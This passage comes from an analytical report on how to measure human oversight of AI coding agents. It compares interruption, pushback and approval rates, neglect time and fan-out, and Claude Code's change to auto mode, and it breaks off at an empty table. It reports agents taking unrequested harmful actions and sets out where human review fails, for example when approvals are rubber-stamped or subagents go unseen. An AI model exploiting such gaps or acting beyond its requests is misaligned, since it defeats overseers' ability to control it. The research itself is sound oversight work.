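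Discarded code affects the ratio too. Of the lines that agents produced, 59.4% survived into commits, and most of the rest was code that the user decided not to commit. The prompts that led to this code stay in the numerator, but the code isn't counted in any divisor based on committed work. If 10 prompts produced 1,000 lines, there were 10 prompts per 1,000 lines written but nearly 17 per 1,000 lines kept. Part of that increase is a result of oversight, since rejecting more code makes the divisor smaller. The survival figure also depends on the sample, and was 44.3% in the April release.

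In 25% of sessions, humans wrote all the committed code, and the agent helped them understand code, find errors or use Git. If the divisor is the number of commits containing agent-written code, it is zero for these sessions, so an average of session ratios would leave out about 4,500 of them. With the same divisor, the pooled ratio would rise from 4.2 to about 5.7 if a quarter of the checkpoints also contained no agent-written code. The agents still did work in these sessions, at a median cost of $1.33 per 100 committed lines, compared with $0.92 in sessions where the human and the agent both wrote code.

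Matching sessions to commits is difficult even when there is agent-written code, because one session may lead to several commits and several sessions may contribute to one commit. Baumann and colleagues could match the committed lines to a session unambiguously in only 47.7% of sessions, and the 59.4% survival figure is based on those sessions.

The dataset also understates how often the divisor is zero. If a user abandons everything the agent produced, the logging program doesn't save the session with a commit, so the session never reaches SWE-chat. Nobody knows how many such sessions there were. If they made up 10% of all sessions and averaged as many prompts as the rest, the true ratio would be 4.7 prompts per checkpoint instead of 4.2. At 30%, it would be 6.1. The missing sessions probably include some of the closest supervision, in which a person looked at the agent's work and threw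 all of it away.

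## Counting turns, sessions or hours

A developer who asks an agent to repair a failing test usually wants the test to pass and lets the agent choose the files and commands. Consistent with this, Claude Code's users make most of the planning decisions in a session but few of the execution decisions. If people delegate goals, the natural measure of oversight is how often they step in per piece of work or per hour.

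Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) adds a practical reason to prefer a longer unit. In about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, each prompt led to about 5 actions when a classifier rated the user a novice at the task, and about 12 when it rated the user an expert. In sessions where Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions, each prompt led to about 16. If a novice and an expert each send one prompt and check the result equally carefully, the novice's rate is 0.2 prompts per action and the expert's is 0.08, but both have sent one prompt per turn.

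Each turn also ends with a chance for the user to inspect the work and redirect it. Prompts per turn would be a useless measure because nearly every turn starts with a prompt, so the ratio is close to one for everybody. Studies that divide by turns therefore count particular human acts, usually interruptions.

### Interruptions in Claude Code

In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that people with around 10 Claude Code sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted it in about 9%. Experienced users also approved fewer actions by hand. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions.

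Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how users oversee agents. Users who approve each action beforehand seldom need to stop one midway, while those who let the agent run have to watch and step in. If so, the newcomers' 5% interruption rate understates their involvement because it leaves out their approvals. Anthropic also suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more human input, and that the default settings steer new users towards approvals whatever their preference.

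The comparison may also partly reflect who keeps using the product. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have differed from other users from the start.

Many interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by their apparent reason:

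| Why the user interrupted | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |

If these shares also hold for experienced users, those users interrupted to correct or inform Claude in about 3% of turns. A faster model might prevent some of the interruptions in the second row, which would lower the measured rate even if people supervised just as carefully.

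Anthropic also reports the average number of human interventions per session for its own staff. This average fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled.

The 3.3 interventions per internal session must include more than interruptions, unless those sessions are unusually long. A typical Claude Code session has about four turns. If users interrupt 9% of turns, a typical session would contain about 0.4 interruptions, and a session would need about 37 turns to reach 3.3. Follow-up messages probably account for most of the difference.

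The 39% fall could mean that staff stepped in less often on the same work, or that they split their work into shorter sessions. The higher success rate makes the first explanation more plausible, but a count of turns per session would be better evidence.

### Why pushback is ten times as common as interruption

The Claude Code sessions in SWE-chat show a similar interruption rate. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted 4.5% of turns, or about one in 22. Users pushed back in another way in 45.7% of turns, so counting both kinds of objection raises the rate to 50.2%, or about one turn in two.

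The main difference is timing. To interrupt, a user has to act while the agent is working. Pushback comes in the next message, after the agent has stopped. A language model read each such message along with the conversation before it and looked for three kinds of pushback:

- Corrections redirect the agent or supply something it missed, as in "you changed the wrong file".
- Rejections refuse or undo the work without saying what to do instead.
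- Failure reports tell the agent that its work is broken, as in "the tests are failing".

If a developer sees the agent editing the wrong file, stopping it immediately counts as an interruption, but complaining ten seconds later, after the agent has finished, counts as pushback. The median Claude Code turn in SWE-chat lasted about 20 seconds, so many turns end before a person has read enough to object.

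The definition of pushback is also broad. A user who changes the requirements halfway through counts as correcting the agent, even if the agent followed the original request exactly. Reports of new errors also count, though they can be an ordinary part of debugging. An analyst who wanted to count only objections to the agent's conduct would exclude some of these changes and reports.

The classifier agreed with human labels on whether a message was pushback in 79 of 100 test cases. If all its errors were false alarms, the true pushback rate would be about 25%, still more than five times the interruption rate. If they were all misses, it would be about two-thirds. False alarms may be more likely, since its instructions favour the pushback label when an unclear message contains words such as "wrong" or "broken".

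The pushback rate also depends on whether the divisor includes each session's opening prompt, which has nothing to push back against. SWE-chat averages about 13 prompts per session. If that average holds for its Claude Code sessions, leaving out the opening prompts would raise the pushback rate from 45.7% to about 50%. In four-turn sessions, a quarter of the prompts are opening prompts, so the same correction would be much larger.

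Anthropic found that Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and that it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In SWE-chat, however, Claude asked in only 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, less often than users interrupted it.

Part of the disagreement may come from what counts as asking. Baumann and colleagues illustrate these stops with Claude Code's dedicated question tool. Anthropic had Claude review completed turns to identify why it stopped, which could also pick up questions in ordinary closing messages.

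### Where a turn starts and stops

An agent's questions also affect the number of turns. Anthropic measures a turn from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. In SWE-chat, a question doesn't end the turn, which continues until the agent writes its response. If an agent works for ten minutes, asks which database to use and then works for another ten, Anthropic's method gives two ten-minute turns, while SWE-chat's gives one longer turn.

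Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* defines a turn as a series of consecutive command-line interactions bounded by human input. This definition works well if prompts are the only human input. But the invented test-fixing session had two prompts and three approvals, so it has five turns if approvals count as human input and two if they don't. Jellyfish Research groups turns into sessions when it studies supervision, because its productivity data fit sessions better.

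A message that a user sends while the agent is working is even harder to classify. In TraceLab, Zhu and colleagues label each step by what started it, either a user message or a tool result. A message sent mid-work reaches the model together with the next tool result, so they label that step tool-initiated. If the message never leads to another model call, it doesn't appear as a step.

Messages sent while an agent is working can be important oversight. A developer might write "leave the login code alone" while the agent continues with the rest of the task. This message neither interrupts the agent nor starts a new turn, so it would be missing from both the numerator and the denominator of a rate of interruptions per turn.

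Subagents don't exchange turns with the user, who may see only a summary of their work. If an analyst counts a subagent's work as part of the main agent's turn, one turn may include several agents working at once. If the analyst counts each subagent's transcript as a separate session, the data will include sessions with no human prompts. For example, when a developer sends four prompts to an agent that starts three subagents, the first method gives one session with four prompts, and the second gives four sessions with an average of one prompt each.

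### Sessions and task episodes

Sessions are easy to count because the product gives each one an identifier, but people use them in very different ways. TraceLab's median session contains one request, which is its term for a turn. The mean is 9.2, and one session in a hundred has more than 137. SyFI TraceLab's *How much work does one coding session, and one request, contain?* reports a mean of 10.1 and the same median for a larger version of the trace.

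So in at least half of these sessions, the user made only one request. The average number of prompts per session mostly reflects the minority of sessions with more than one.

The median TraceLab session lasted 5.1 minutes, but one in a hundred lasted more than 206 hours (over eight days). If one developer keeps a session open all week and another starts a new one for every request, the first could have dozens of human acts per session and the second only one, even if both give the same instructions and corrections.

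The task episode is the unit closest to what people delegate. A developer who fixes three unrelated bugs in one session with six prompts averages two prompts per episode. If building one feature takes three sessions of four prompts each, that episode has 12 prompts. Logs don't record where an episode begins or ends, so an analyst has to infer it.

A simple method is to start a new episode after a long silence. In TraceLab, half of the waits for a user's next message were shorter than 1.4 minutes, and a tenth were longer than 20.6 minutes. The average session has eight or more such waits, so a cutoff of about 20 minutes would add almost one break per session. This would nearly double the number of units and cut the prompts in each by almost half. The rule would also split a task when the developer went to lunch, and it would miss a new task that began straight after the last one.

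An alternative is to have a model read the conversation and look for changes of goal. Baumann and colleagues do something close to this when they sort users into behavioural types. Their classifier lists the distinct goals in each session and notes whether the user's goal changed, not counting moves between sub-tasks of one larger objective. But the list is only used to help the model choose a single label for the whole session.

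Such judgements are difficult even for people. Two human annotators chose the same behavioural type in 71 of 90 sessions, and the model matched their agreed labels in 69 of 100. Marking the exact message where one task ends and another begins would probably be harder.

Anthropic's study of expertise avoids the problem by labeling each session with one type of work and one judgment of whether it succeeded. This suits a session with a single purpose, but if someone fixes a bug and then spends an hour writing a report, one label has to cover both tasks.

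The main results from SWE-chat, TraceLab and Claude Code are per prompt, turn, session or commit. None of them includes an oversight rate per task episode to compare with the per-turn rates of 5%, 9% and 45.7%.

### Three kinds of time

Unlike a turn or a session, an hour has the same length in every product. Longer turns give people more time to interrupt. Suppose a user interrupts at random, on average once every 15 minutes of agent work. About 5% of 45-second turns would contain an interruption, and nearly 10% of 90-second turns would, although the average rate is four interruptions per hour of agent work in both cases. If experienced users' turns last longer, this could explain part of the rise from 5% to 9%.

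"An hour" can mean three things. Elapsed time runs from the start of a session to its end. Agent working time includes only time when the model is generating text or a tool is running. Human attention time is the time a person spends reading, thinking, deciding and typing because of the agent.

To compare the first two, the table divides TraceLab's average of 9.2 requests per session by the average session length under different rules.

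| Measure of time | Average per session | Requests per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 8.2 hours | 1.1 |
| Elapsed time, with each human wait capped at one hour | 1.8 hours | 5.1 |
| Agent working time | about 40 minutes | 14 |

Zhu and colleagues find that waiting for people, which they call "human thinking", makes up 92.3% of session time. A session left open overnight adds many hours of waiting. If each wait is capped at one hour, the share falls to 64.3%.

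SWE-chat excludes every idle period longer than two minutes from session time. A ten-minute pause would add ten minutes to TraceLab's capped time and nothing to SWE-chat's. If the developer spent those ten minutes reading the agent's code, SWE-chat's rule would exclude some of the most careful oversight in the session.

Recorded agent working time can also include time spent waiting for a human. When Claude Code asks the user a question through its question tool, TraceLab records the wait, which can last for minutes, as tool execution. Permission requests cause a similar problem. Most of Codex's tool calls have two recorded durations, one from request to result and one for the tool's own running time. These calls totaled 418 hours by the first measure and 342 by the second. Zhu and colleagues suspect that waiting for approval accounts for some of the longest gaps. For Claude Code, they had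 only the time from request to result.

No log records a developer's attention. A developer may watch closely while the agent works, or read email while the agent waits for a prompt. Attention time can therefore overlap with the agent's working time, and it can be much shorter than the gap before the next prompt.

### How long agents work in one turn

Turn duration measures how long an agent works before it stops or someone stops it. Anthropic found a median of around 45 seconds in Claude Code, and it stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The longest turns changed much more, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

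Only one turn in a thousand lasts longer than the 99.9th percentile. With four turns in a typical session, that is about one such turn every 250 sessions. The 99.9th percentile therefore reflects the most ambitious use and is very weak evidence about ordinary supervision.

The increase was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that better models were not the only cause. It suggests that experienced users were also coming to trust the product with larger tasks. After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter. The number of users had doubled by mid-February, and people returning from the holidays may have moved from hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. Either change could shorten the longest turns even if each person gave the agent as much freedom as before.

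Anthropic calls turn duration an imperfect proxy for autonomy because several things affect it. Turns get shorter when models are faster or when subagents work on parts of a task at the same time, and longer when tasks are more ambitious.

Faster text generation can shorten a turn without changing the work or the human involvement. Anthropic's Fast Mode, for example, made its Opus 4.6 model generate text 2.5 times as fast. In TraceLab, generating text takes about 40% of the time in a request and running tools about 60%. If a 45-minute turn had the same mix, Fast Mode would cut text generation from 18 minutes to about 7 and leave the 27 minutes of running tools unchanged, so the turn would last about 34 minutes.

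The length of the longest turns also depends heavily on the sample. In SWE-chat, the 99.9th percentile for Claude Code was 55 minutes. In TraceLab, which also includes Codex, one request in a hundred took longer than 44 minutes. Turns of about that length were roughly ten times as common among TraceLab's 43 developers as among Claude Code users in January.

A fourth measure, the time a task would take a person, is easy to confuse with these. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a human nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. Anthropic points out that this measures task difficulty, not how long the model runs. If an agent finished a five-hour task in 20 minutes and a human acted once during it, the rate would be three human acts per hour of agent work but 0.2 per hour of human-equivalent work.

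### Attention demand and fan-out

Researchers who study how people control robots measured supervision in units of time long before coding agents existed. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Olsen and Goodrich started from how long a person can ignore a robot before it stops being useful. Their example is a robot that drives in whatever direction the user sets. It makes good progress at first, but without new instructions it eventually stops at a tree or a rock.

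The neglect time, NT, is how long the robot's effectiveness stays above an acceptable minimum after the user last paid attention to it. The interaction effort, IE, is roughly the time the user needs to get it working well again. From these two quantities, Olsen and Goodrich define three others:

robot attention demand = IE / (IE + NT)

free time = 1 − robot attention demand

fan-out = 1 / robot attention demand = (IE + NT) / IE

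Robot attention demand is the fraction of the user's time that one robot takes up. Fan-out estimates how many robots of that kind one person can operate.

Suppose a coding agent works usefully for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of the developer's attention. Its attention demand is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The developer has 90% of the time free and could in theory run 10 such agents.

Suppose a faster model does the same 9 minutes of work in 3.6 minutes. The developer still spends 1 minute on each piece of work, but the attention demand rises to about 22% and the fan-out falls to 4.6. Measured per hour, the developer seems to supervise the faster agent more closely, even though the supervision of each piece of work hasn't changed. Olsen and Goodrich describe the reverse case, in which slowing a robot down increases its neglect time without making it more capable.

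A turn's duration resembles neglect time, but neglect time ends when the robot stops being effective. If a coding agent spends the last 30 minutes of a 40-minute turn on a repair that can't work, the neglect time is only 10 minutes. Even a person watching may not notice the problem, because progress can look good until the agent reaches a dead end. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that drives quickly towards its target and into a cul-de-sac.

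They also found that neglect time depends on the user. People often step in before the robot has a problem, and those who don't trust it step in sooner. A short interval between instructions can therefore come from a weak agent or a cautious supervisor.

Interaction effort is harder to measure because most of it is mental. Olsen and Goodrich suggest giving the user a second task, such as mental arithmetic. If a new interface lets the user do more arithmetic while the robot performs just as well, the robot must be taking less of the user's attention. This would work for coding agents in a laboratory, but ordinary usage logs contain no similar measure.

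Later work used the same quantities to study multitasking. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* measured fan-out and the time a robot stays active, and calculated interaction effort from them. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) used neglect tolerance to judge how well the free time a robot leaves its operator can support other tasks, including running more robots.

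### Human independence in ALFUS

NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, included similar ratios in a framework called Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS). The 2007 volume on its metrics scores an unmanned system for human independence, the complexity of its mission and the complexity of its environment. Two of the measures of human independence compare human time with the length of the mission:

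human intervention time / mission time

human planning time / mission time

NIST links the first ratio to neglect tolerance. It describes the second as the portion of the mission plan that a human prepares in advance, which separates setting the task from supervising it. The two would often be hard to separate in a coding log, because a developer may write half the plan in the opening prompt and the rest in corrections.

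Other measures of human independence include the operator's workload and the level at which the operator gives instructions, which ranges from assigning a whole mission to controlling individual motors. An agent that gets one instruction per hour is left with far more to decide if the instruction is "build the payment page" than if it is "change line 40".

The meaning of "intervention" varies within ALFUS, as it does in studies of coding agents. The framework's volume of definitions, also from NIST, limits the term to an unanticipated human action or input that the system needs to complete a task. The volume on metrics describes intervention time more broadly, as the share of time operators spend interacting with the system.

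In the invented test-fixing session, the developer spent 6 of the 12 minutes reading, typing or deciding, so the ratio is 50% by the broad definition. The narrow definition counts only the correction, not the opening request or the three expected approvals. If the developer took 2 minutes to notice the mistake and write the correction, the ratio falls to 17%.

NIST uses a washing machine to explain why independence from humans isn't enough to establish autonomy. The machine needs no help during a wash, but it isn't highly autonomous because its task and surroundings are simple. Similarly, a coding agent that runs for an hour without human input may have repaired a difficult fault or only repeated the same slow test.

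### When one person runs several agents

Most of the measures above assume that one person is watching one agent. Suppose a developer runs four agents at once for an hour and performs 12 oversight acts. That is 12 acts per hour of the developer's time, but 3 per hour of agent work if all four agents worked throughout.

Elapsed time is misleading too, because the four sessions add up to four hours although the developer worked for one. While the developer reads the first agent's code, the other three may be waiting, and their logs record those minutes as human delay. The long waits in TraceLab may include some of this time. Its public data include timestamps and a pseudonym for each user, so an analyst could put each person's sessions on a single timeline and check whether they were active in one session while another waited.

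Running more agents also makes each one harder to supervise. Olsen and Goodrich divide interaction effort into choosing which robot to help, regaining context on its situation, planning what to do and expressing the instruction. The first two grow with the number of robots, and Olsen and Goodrich think regaining context is probably the main limit on fan-out.

In the earlier example, 1 minute of attention for every 9 minutes of work gave a fan-out of 10. With several agents on different projects, the developer might need 3 minutes to reread each conversation before replying. The fan-out would then be (3 + 9)/3, or 4. If the developer started 10 agents anyway, most of them would spend much of their time waiting. Each session's log would make the developer look inattentive, even though they were busy the whole time.

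There may also be too little work to divide among the agents. Olsen and Goodrich call this task saturation and note that sending several robots after the same target is pointless. Robots in a crowded space also get in each other's way, as coding agents might if they edited the same files. In either case, measured fan-out would be low even if each agent needed very little attention.

A person overseeing several agents needs some way to choose which one to look at next. Checking them in turn gives each agent equal time but may leave an urgent problem waiting. An automatic alert makes the choice for the person, but it works only if it detects the right problem. If a coding product alerts the user only when an agent asks a question or stops, most of the recorded oversight will go to those agents, and an agent that keeps changing the wrong files without asking or stopping may get none.

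## Counting the moments when a human is asked to decide

The main argument for using permission requests as the denominator is that each request brings one agent to the user's attention and usually makes that agent wait for an answer. When a tool call runs without a request, the user has no recorded chance to refuse it, so a rate that counts the call in its denominator reflects the product's settings as well as the user's conduct.

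For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Almost half of the interviewees said they understood their agent's behaviour only partly or not at all. The researchers therefore conclude that permission requests are a key point at which users can shape what the agent may do.

The number of human decisions per request would be close to one for everyone, much like prompts per turn, so the informative figure is the share of requests that users approve or refuse.

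### What users approve and reject

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) reports several such figures. An allow-rule is a saved setting that lets matching commands run without a request.

| Measure in Claude Code | Figure |
|---|---|
| Permission requests that users approve | 97% |
| Proposed plans that users reject | 39% |
| Interactive sessions that start with requests switched off | 25% |
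| Active command-line users with a hand-made allow-rule for shell commands (June 2026) | 49.5% |

Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click through without reading, but it also grants that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. The second point weakens the first. Let d be the share of requests that are dangerous, s the share of dangerous requests a user refuses, and f the share of harmless requests the user refuses. Then

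approval rate = 1 − d × s − (1 − d) × f

Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and two users treat harmless requests alike. If one user refuses every dangerous request and the other refuses a tenth of them, their approval rates would differ by less than 0.1 percentage points. If dangerous requests are that rare, the 97% mostly reflects how often users refuse harmless requests they don't want.

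The 39% for plans shows that users do read some of the requests they get. But rejecting a plan is milder than refusing a command. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the alternative to approving a plan is to keep planning and tell Claude what to change, so a user who wants one small improvement would choose it. One approved plan may also cover dozens of tool calls, so permission requests are not units of equal size either. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* says the company introduced planning mode partly because users sometimes tune out repeated requests, and that it moves their review from single steps to the overall strategy.

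The 25% of sessions that start with approval requests switched off contribute almost nothing to the 97% approval rate, because it covers only sessions where the product still requests approval. Averaging per-session approval rates would also leave out most of the sessions that start with requests off.

Many of the allow-rules are also very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which it considers nearly equivalent in practice. If both percentages are shares of all active command-line users, as their sum suggests, almost everyone with a hand-made rule has one that lets the agent run nearly anything.

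### What an allow-rule does to the figures

Suppose an agent runs 100 shell commands. An allow-rule covers 80 of them, and the product asks the user about the other 20. If the user approves 97% of those requests, they give about 19 approvals for the 100 commands.

The user now adds a rule that covers half of the remaining 20. If the user approved those commands as often as the rest, the result is about 10 approvals per 100 commands, and still 97% of requests. The two figures are related by

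approvals per command = requests per command × share of requests approved

The new rule halves the first term on the right, from 0.20 to 0.10, and doesn't change the second. Someone who saw only the 97% would not notice that the user had given up half their chances to refuse.

In practice the approval rate may also fall, making the user look stricter even though they have given the agent more freedom. This is because people tend to write rules for commands they always approve. The original 20 requests contain 0.6 refusals on average. If the new rule removes 10 requests that the user would certainly have approved, the remaining 10 still contain 0.6 refusals, and the approval rate drops from 97% to 94%.

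### One dangerous command among routine ones

To test whether people would refuse a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

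143 testers (13.6%) refused, with a sampling error of about plus or minus 2 percentage points. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The automated check Anthropic compared them with blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

This is much better evidence about scrutiny than the 97%, because every tester faced a command that called for a refusal. It also suggests that people overstate how careful they are. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, and 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely than others. Some admitted to less care, with 20.6% saying they approve by default and 33.6% saying they have become less careful over time. The testers and the survey respondents were different people, though,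 so the gap between what people say and what they do can't be measured exactly.

The 13.6% figure is a poor estimate of how often developers refuse dangerous commands at work. The testers were not working on their own code, and developers have more reason to read a request when their own files are at stake. The testers also knew about the evaluation, which could have made them more attentive or convinced them that the organisers would not let anything go wrong.

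The fall from 17% to 5% depends less on the setting, since both figures come from the same one. But testers who clicked through requests quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 of them, in which case the later group was less careful from the start. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it commissioned the study and published it in support of a change to its own product.

### Why more approvals can mean less scrutiny

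A developer who can spare five minutes for 10 requests has 30 seconds for each. With 60 requests, the developer has 5 seconds for each. If the agent ran 100 commands in both cases, the second case has six times as many approvals per command but a sixth of the time to think about each request. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed complained that having to click something every 10 seconds defeats the point of being faster.

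More time wouldn't always help, because a request may not contain the information the user needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let actions through automatically, in some cases to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, some of which are also among the 80, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a script called `setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

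The chance that a person stops a dangerous command has two parts:

chance of stopping it = chance that the product asks × chance that the person refuses when asked

The testers' refusal rates can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose one product asks about every action, so a dangerous command typically arrives after more than 50 other requests, and users refuse it 5% of the time. A second product asks rarely, and its users refuse 17% of the dangerous commands they are asked about, but it doesn't ask about all of them. The second product stops more dangerous commands if it asks about more than 5/17, or 29%, of them. If it asks about 60%, its users stop about 10% of all dangerous commands, twice the first product's rate, yet the first product would score higher on approvals per action.

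### Approving actions or being able to step in

A more radical view is that no count of human acts measures oversight, because oversight depends on whether a person can notice a problem and intervene. Anthropic's advice against rules that require approval of every action is based on this view. The company expects such rules to create friction without necessarily making agents safer, and its main evidence is that experienced users shift from approving actions to interrupting the agent. It asks product developers to give users a trustworthy view of what the agent is doing and a simple way to redirect it, neither of which a log could count as an event.

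*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise describes oversight as changing form with experience rather than disappearing, but it relies on Anthropic's measurements for this, so it isn't independent support. The survey by Salerno and colleagues does provide independent support. In it, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop the agent while it works, and 52.3% said they check the result afterwards. Passi and Singh, who did their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, also count the limits and permissions that people set before an agent starts as a form of control. If a researcher there gave an agent no access to the raw data, that could protect the data better than any number of approvals, but it wouldn't appear in a count of permission requests.

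The difficulty with this view is that logs don't record an unused ability to intervene. The ability may also be weaker than it seems, because people who can't see what agents are doing have trouble knowing when to stop them. In the same survey, 62.6% of respondents had doubts about whether agents do what they claim to be doing, and one interviewee said that you can't really perceive what subagents are up to.

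*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes testing this ability by planting known errors in an agent's output and checking whether the user catches them. Anthropic's study with the testers worked on the same principle, and its result is a problem for both views. Every tester could have refused the command, since the agent was paused and the command was on the screen, but most approved it.

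Those who favor approval before an agent acts seldom want it for every action. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends pausing high-risk operations until a person with enough context has reviewed them, and logging the time of each decision and the reviewer's identity. It warns that sending every action to a human produces "rubber-stamp approvals" and that sending none produces "unbounded autonomy". Its approach has two advantages over relying on interruptions. Approval comes before the harm, whereas an interruption can't stop an email that has already been sent. The log also identifies who made each decision, so that person can answer for it later.

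Approval can involve more than a yes or no. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Amazon's Bedrock Agents can also hand control back to a person, who may change the details of the proposed action before it runs. It is unclear how to count an action changed this way in a tally of approvals and refusals.

A third argument for asking people at the time of an action is that they are bad at deciding in advance what to forbid. Salerno and colleagues cite a trial by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Policies the participants wrote themselves blocked less overreach than either human approval or automated review of each action. When participants could set standing rules, they mostly chose to have the agent ask. Yet a human had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions as they came up. The trial therefore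 supports reviewing actions one at a time more strongly than it supports having a human review them.

Among the survey respondents, 22.4% refuse blanket permission and prefer the agent to ask each time. They come closest to arguing that a human should approve every action. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, which serve real customers. These respondents and Anthropic mostly agree about dangerous actions but disagree about routine ones, which make up most of the count.

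### The change of default in August 2026

When Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* appeared in March 2026, Claude Code by default asked users to approve every file write and shell command. From 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user had already chosen a different default. In auto mode, reads and most edits inside the project folder go ahead, and a second model reviews most other actions instead of the user.

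The change has since reached most interactive use of Claude Code. Anthropic's release notes record these steps:

| Date (2026) | Sessions affected |
|---|---|
| 25 September | Interactive sessions through other companies' cloud services, or with usage reporting switched off, start in auto mode |
| 28 September | Interactive terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode on every plan and provider |
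| 16 October | Non-interactive runs through other providers, with usage reporting off or on a fresh installation, go back to starting in manual mode |

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week, again on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In late November, exceptions remained for older versions of Claude Code, for people and organisations with their own settings, and for organisations configured for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. Sessions in HIPAA-configured organisations start in manual mode unless someone chooses otherwise.

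A default like this can suddenly change a ratio based on approvals. In the example with 100 commands, the user gave about 19 approvals. If auto mode leaves only one request, the number of approvals falls to one at most, even though the user is just as careful as before.

The share of requests approved is also unsafe to compare before and after the change. According to Anthropic, some of the remaining requests come from users' rules telling the product always to ask. Others appear after the automated check has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session, when the product goes back to asking the user. Because these requests are an unusual selection, a rise in refusals from, say, 3% to 20% could be due to riskier requests.

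Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working rather than stop to ask clarifying questions, so a numerator that includes answers to those questions would shrink as well. But some commands get more review than before, because auto mode suspends the broadest allow-rules. For example, a Python command that used to run without a request may now go through the automated check. Coverage would rise if the analyst counted automated review, but fall if only human review counted.

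If oversight means the ability to intervene, little may have changed, because the user can still interrupt at any time. But the agent used to stop at each request until the user looked, and without those requests the user has to notice problems unprompted.

### Harm per flagged session

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts that had consented to the use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Harm at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database, from actions the user had not explicitly requested, occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Such harm was more common in manual sessions at every severity level tested.

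Both percentages have flagged sessions as their divisor, so they depend on how often the system flags each kind. An invented case with equal numbers of sessions shows how much this could matter:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 (6.3%) | 72 (2.4%) |

Here auto mode has a lower rate than manual mode per flagged session but a higher rate per session. This reversal happens whenever the system flags auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. If it flags auto mode sessions less often than manual ones, the published figures understate auto mode's advantage.

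Session length could raise or lower the 2.4%. Auto mode lets agents work for longer, and a long session has more chances to be flagged for something minor, which would add mild cases to the divisor and lower the figure. It also has more chances to contain serious harm, which would raise it. If flagged auto mode sessions had three times as many commands as flagged manual ones, and each harmful session contained one harmful command, the rate of harm per command would be about eight times lower in auto mode, rather than 2.6 times.

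A harmful action in a manual session may have run under an allow-rule, without anyone approving that particular action. Users also chose auto mode for themselves in May and June. Those who followed Anthropic's advice to review sensitive operations personally would have kept manual approval for sessions in which an agent could reach a production database. Manual sessions would then contain more serious harm than auto sessions, even if reviewers prevented much of it.

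## How far the result moves when only the unit changes

Keeping the human acts fixed and changing only the unit they are divided by isolates the effect of that unit. The largest dataset that allows this is in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, by Liu and colleagues. It is a sample of the records that GitHub Copilot's coding agent sent from the code editors Visual Studio and VS Code in the first week of June 2026. The sample covers 3.2 million users, all in the United States, and contains 13.5 million sessions, 95.1 million turns, 760.5 million model calls and 774.7 million tool calls.

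Each record gives the time and duration of a call, the name of the model or tool, and whether the call succeeded. The researchers did not collect prompts, code or the details of what a tool was told to do. Anonymous identifiers let them link calls from the same session and sessions from the same user.

Every turn in the data begins with exactly one user prompt, so the numerator is 95.1 million prompts. The published figures don't support any other numerator. The records show when a user cancelled a turn, since the researchers use this to predict how long users will stay idle, but the researchers don't report a cancellation rate. Without the text of the prompts, an analyst can't tell a correction from a new task.

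### The same prompts under different divisors

| Divisor | Amount in the data | User prompts |
|---|---|---|
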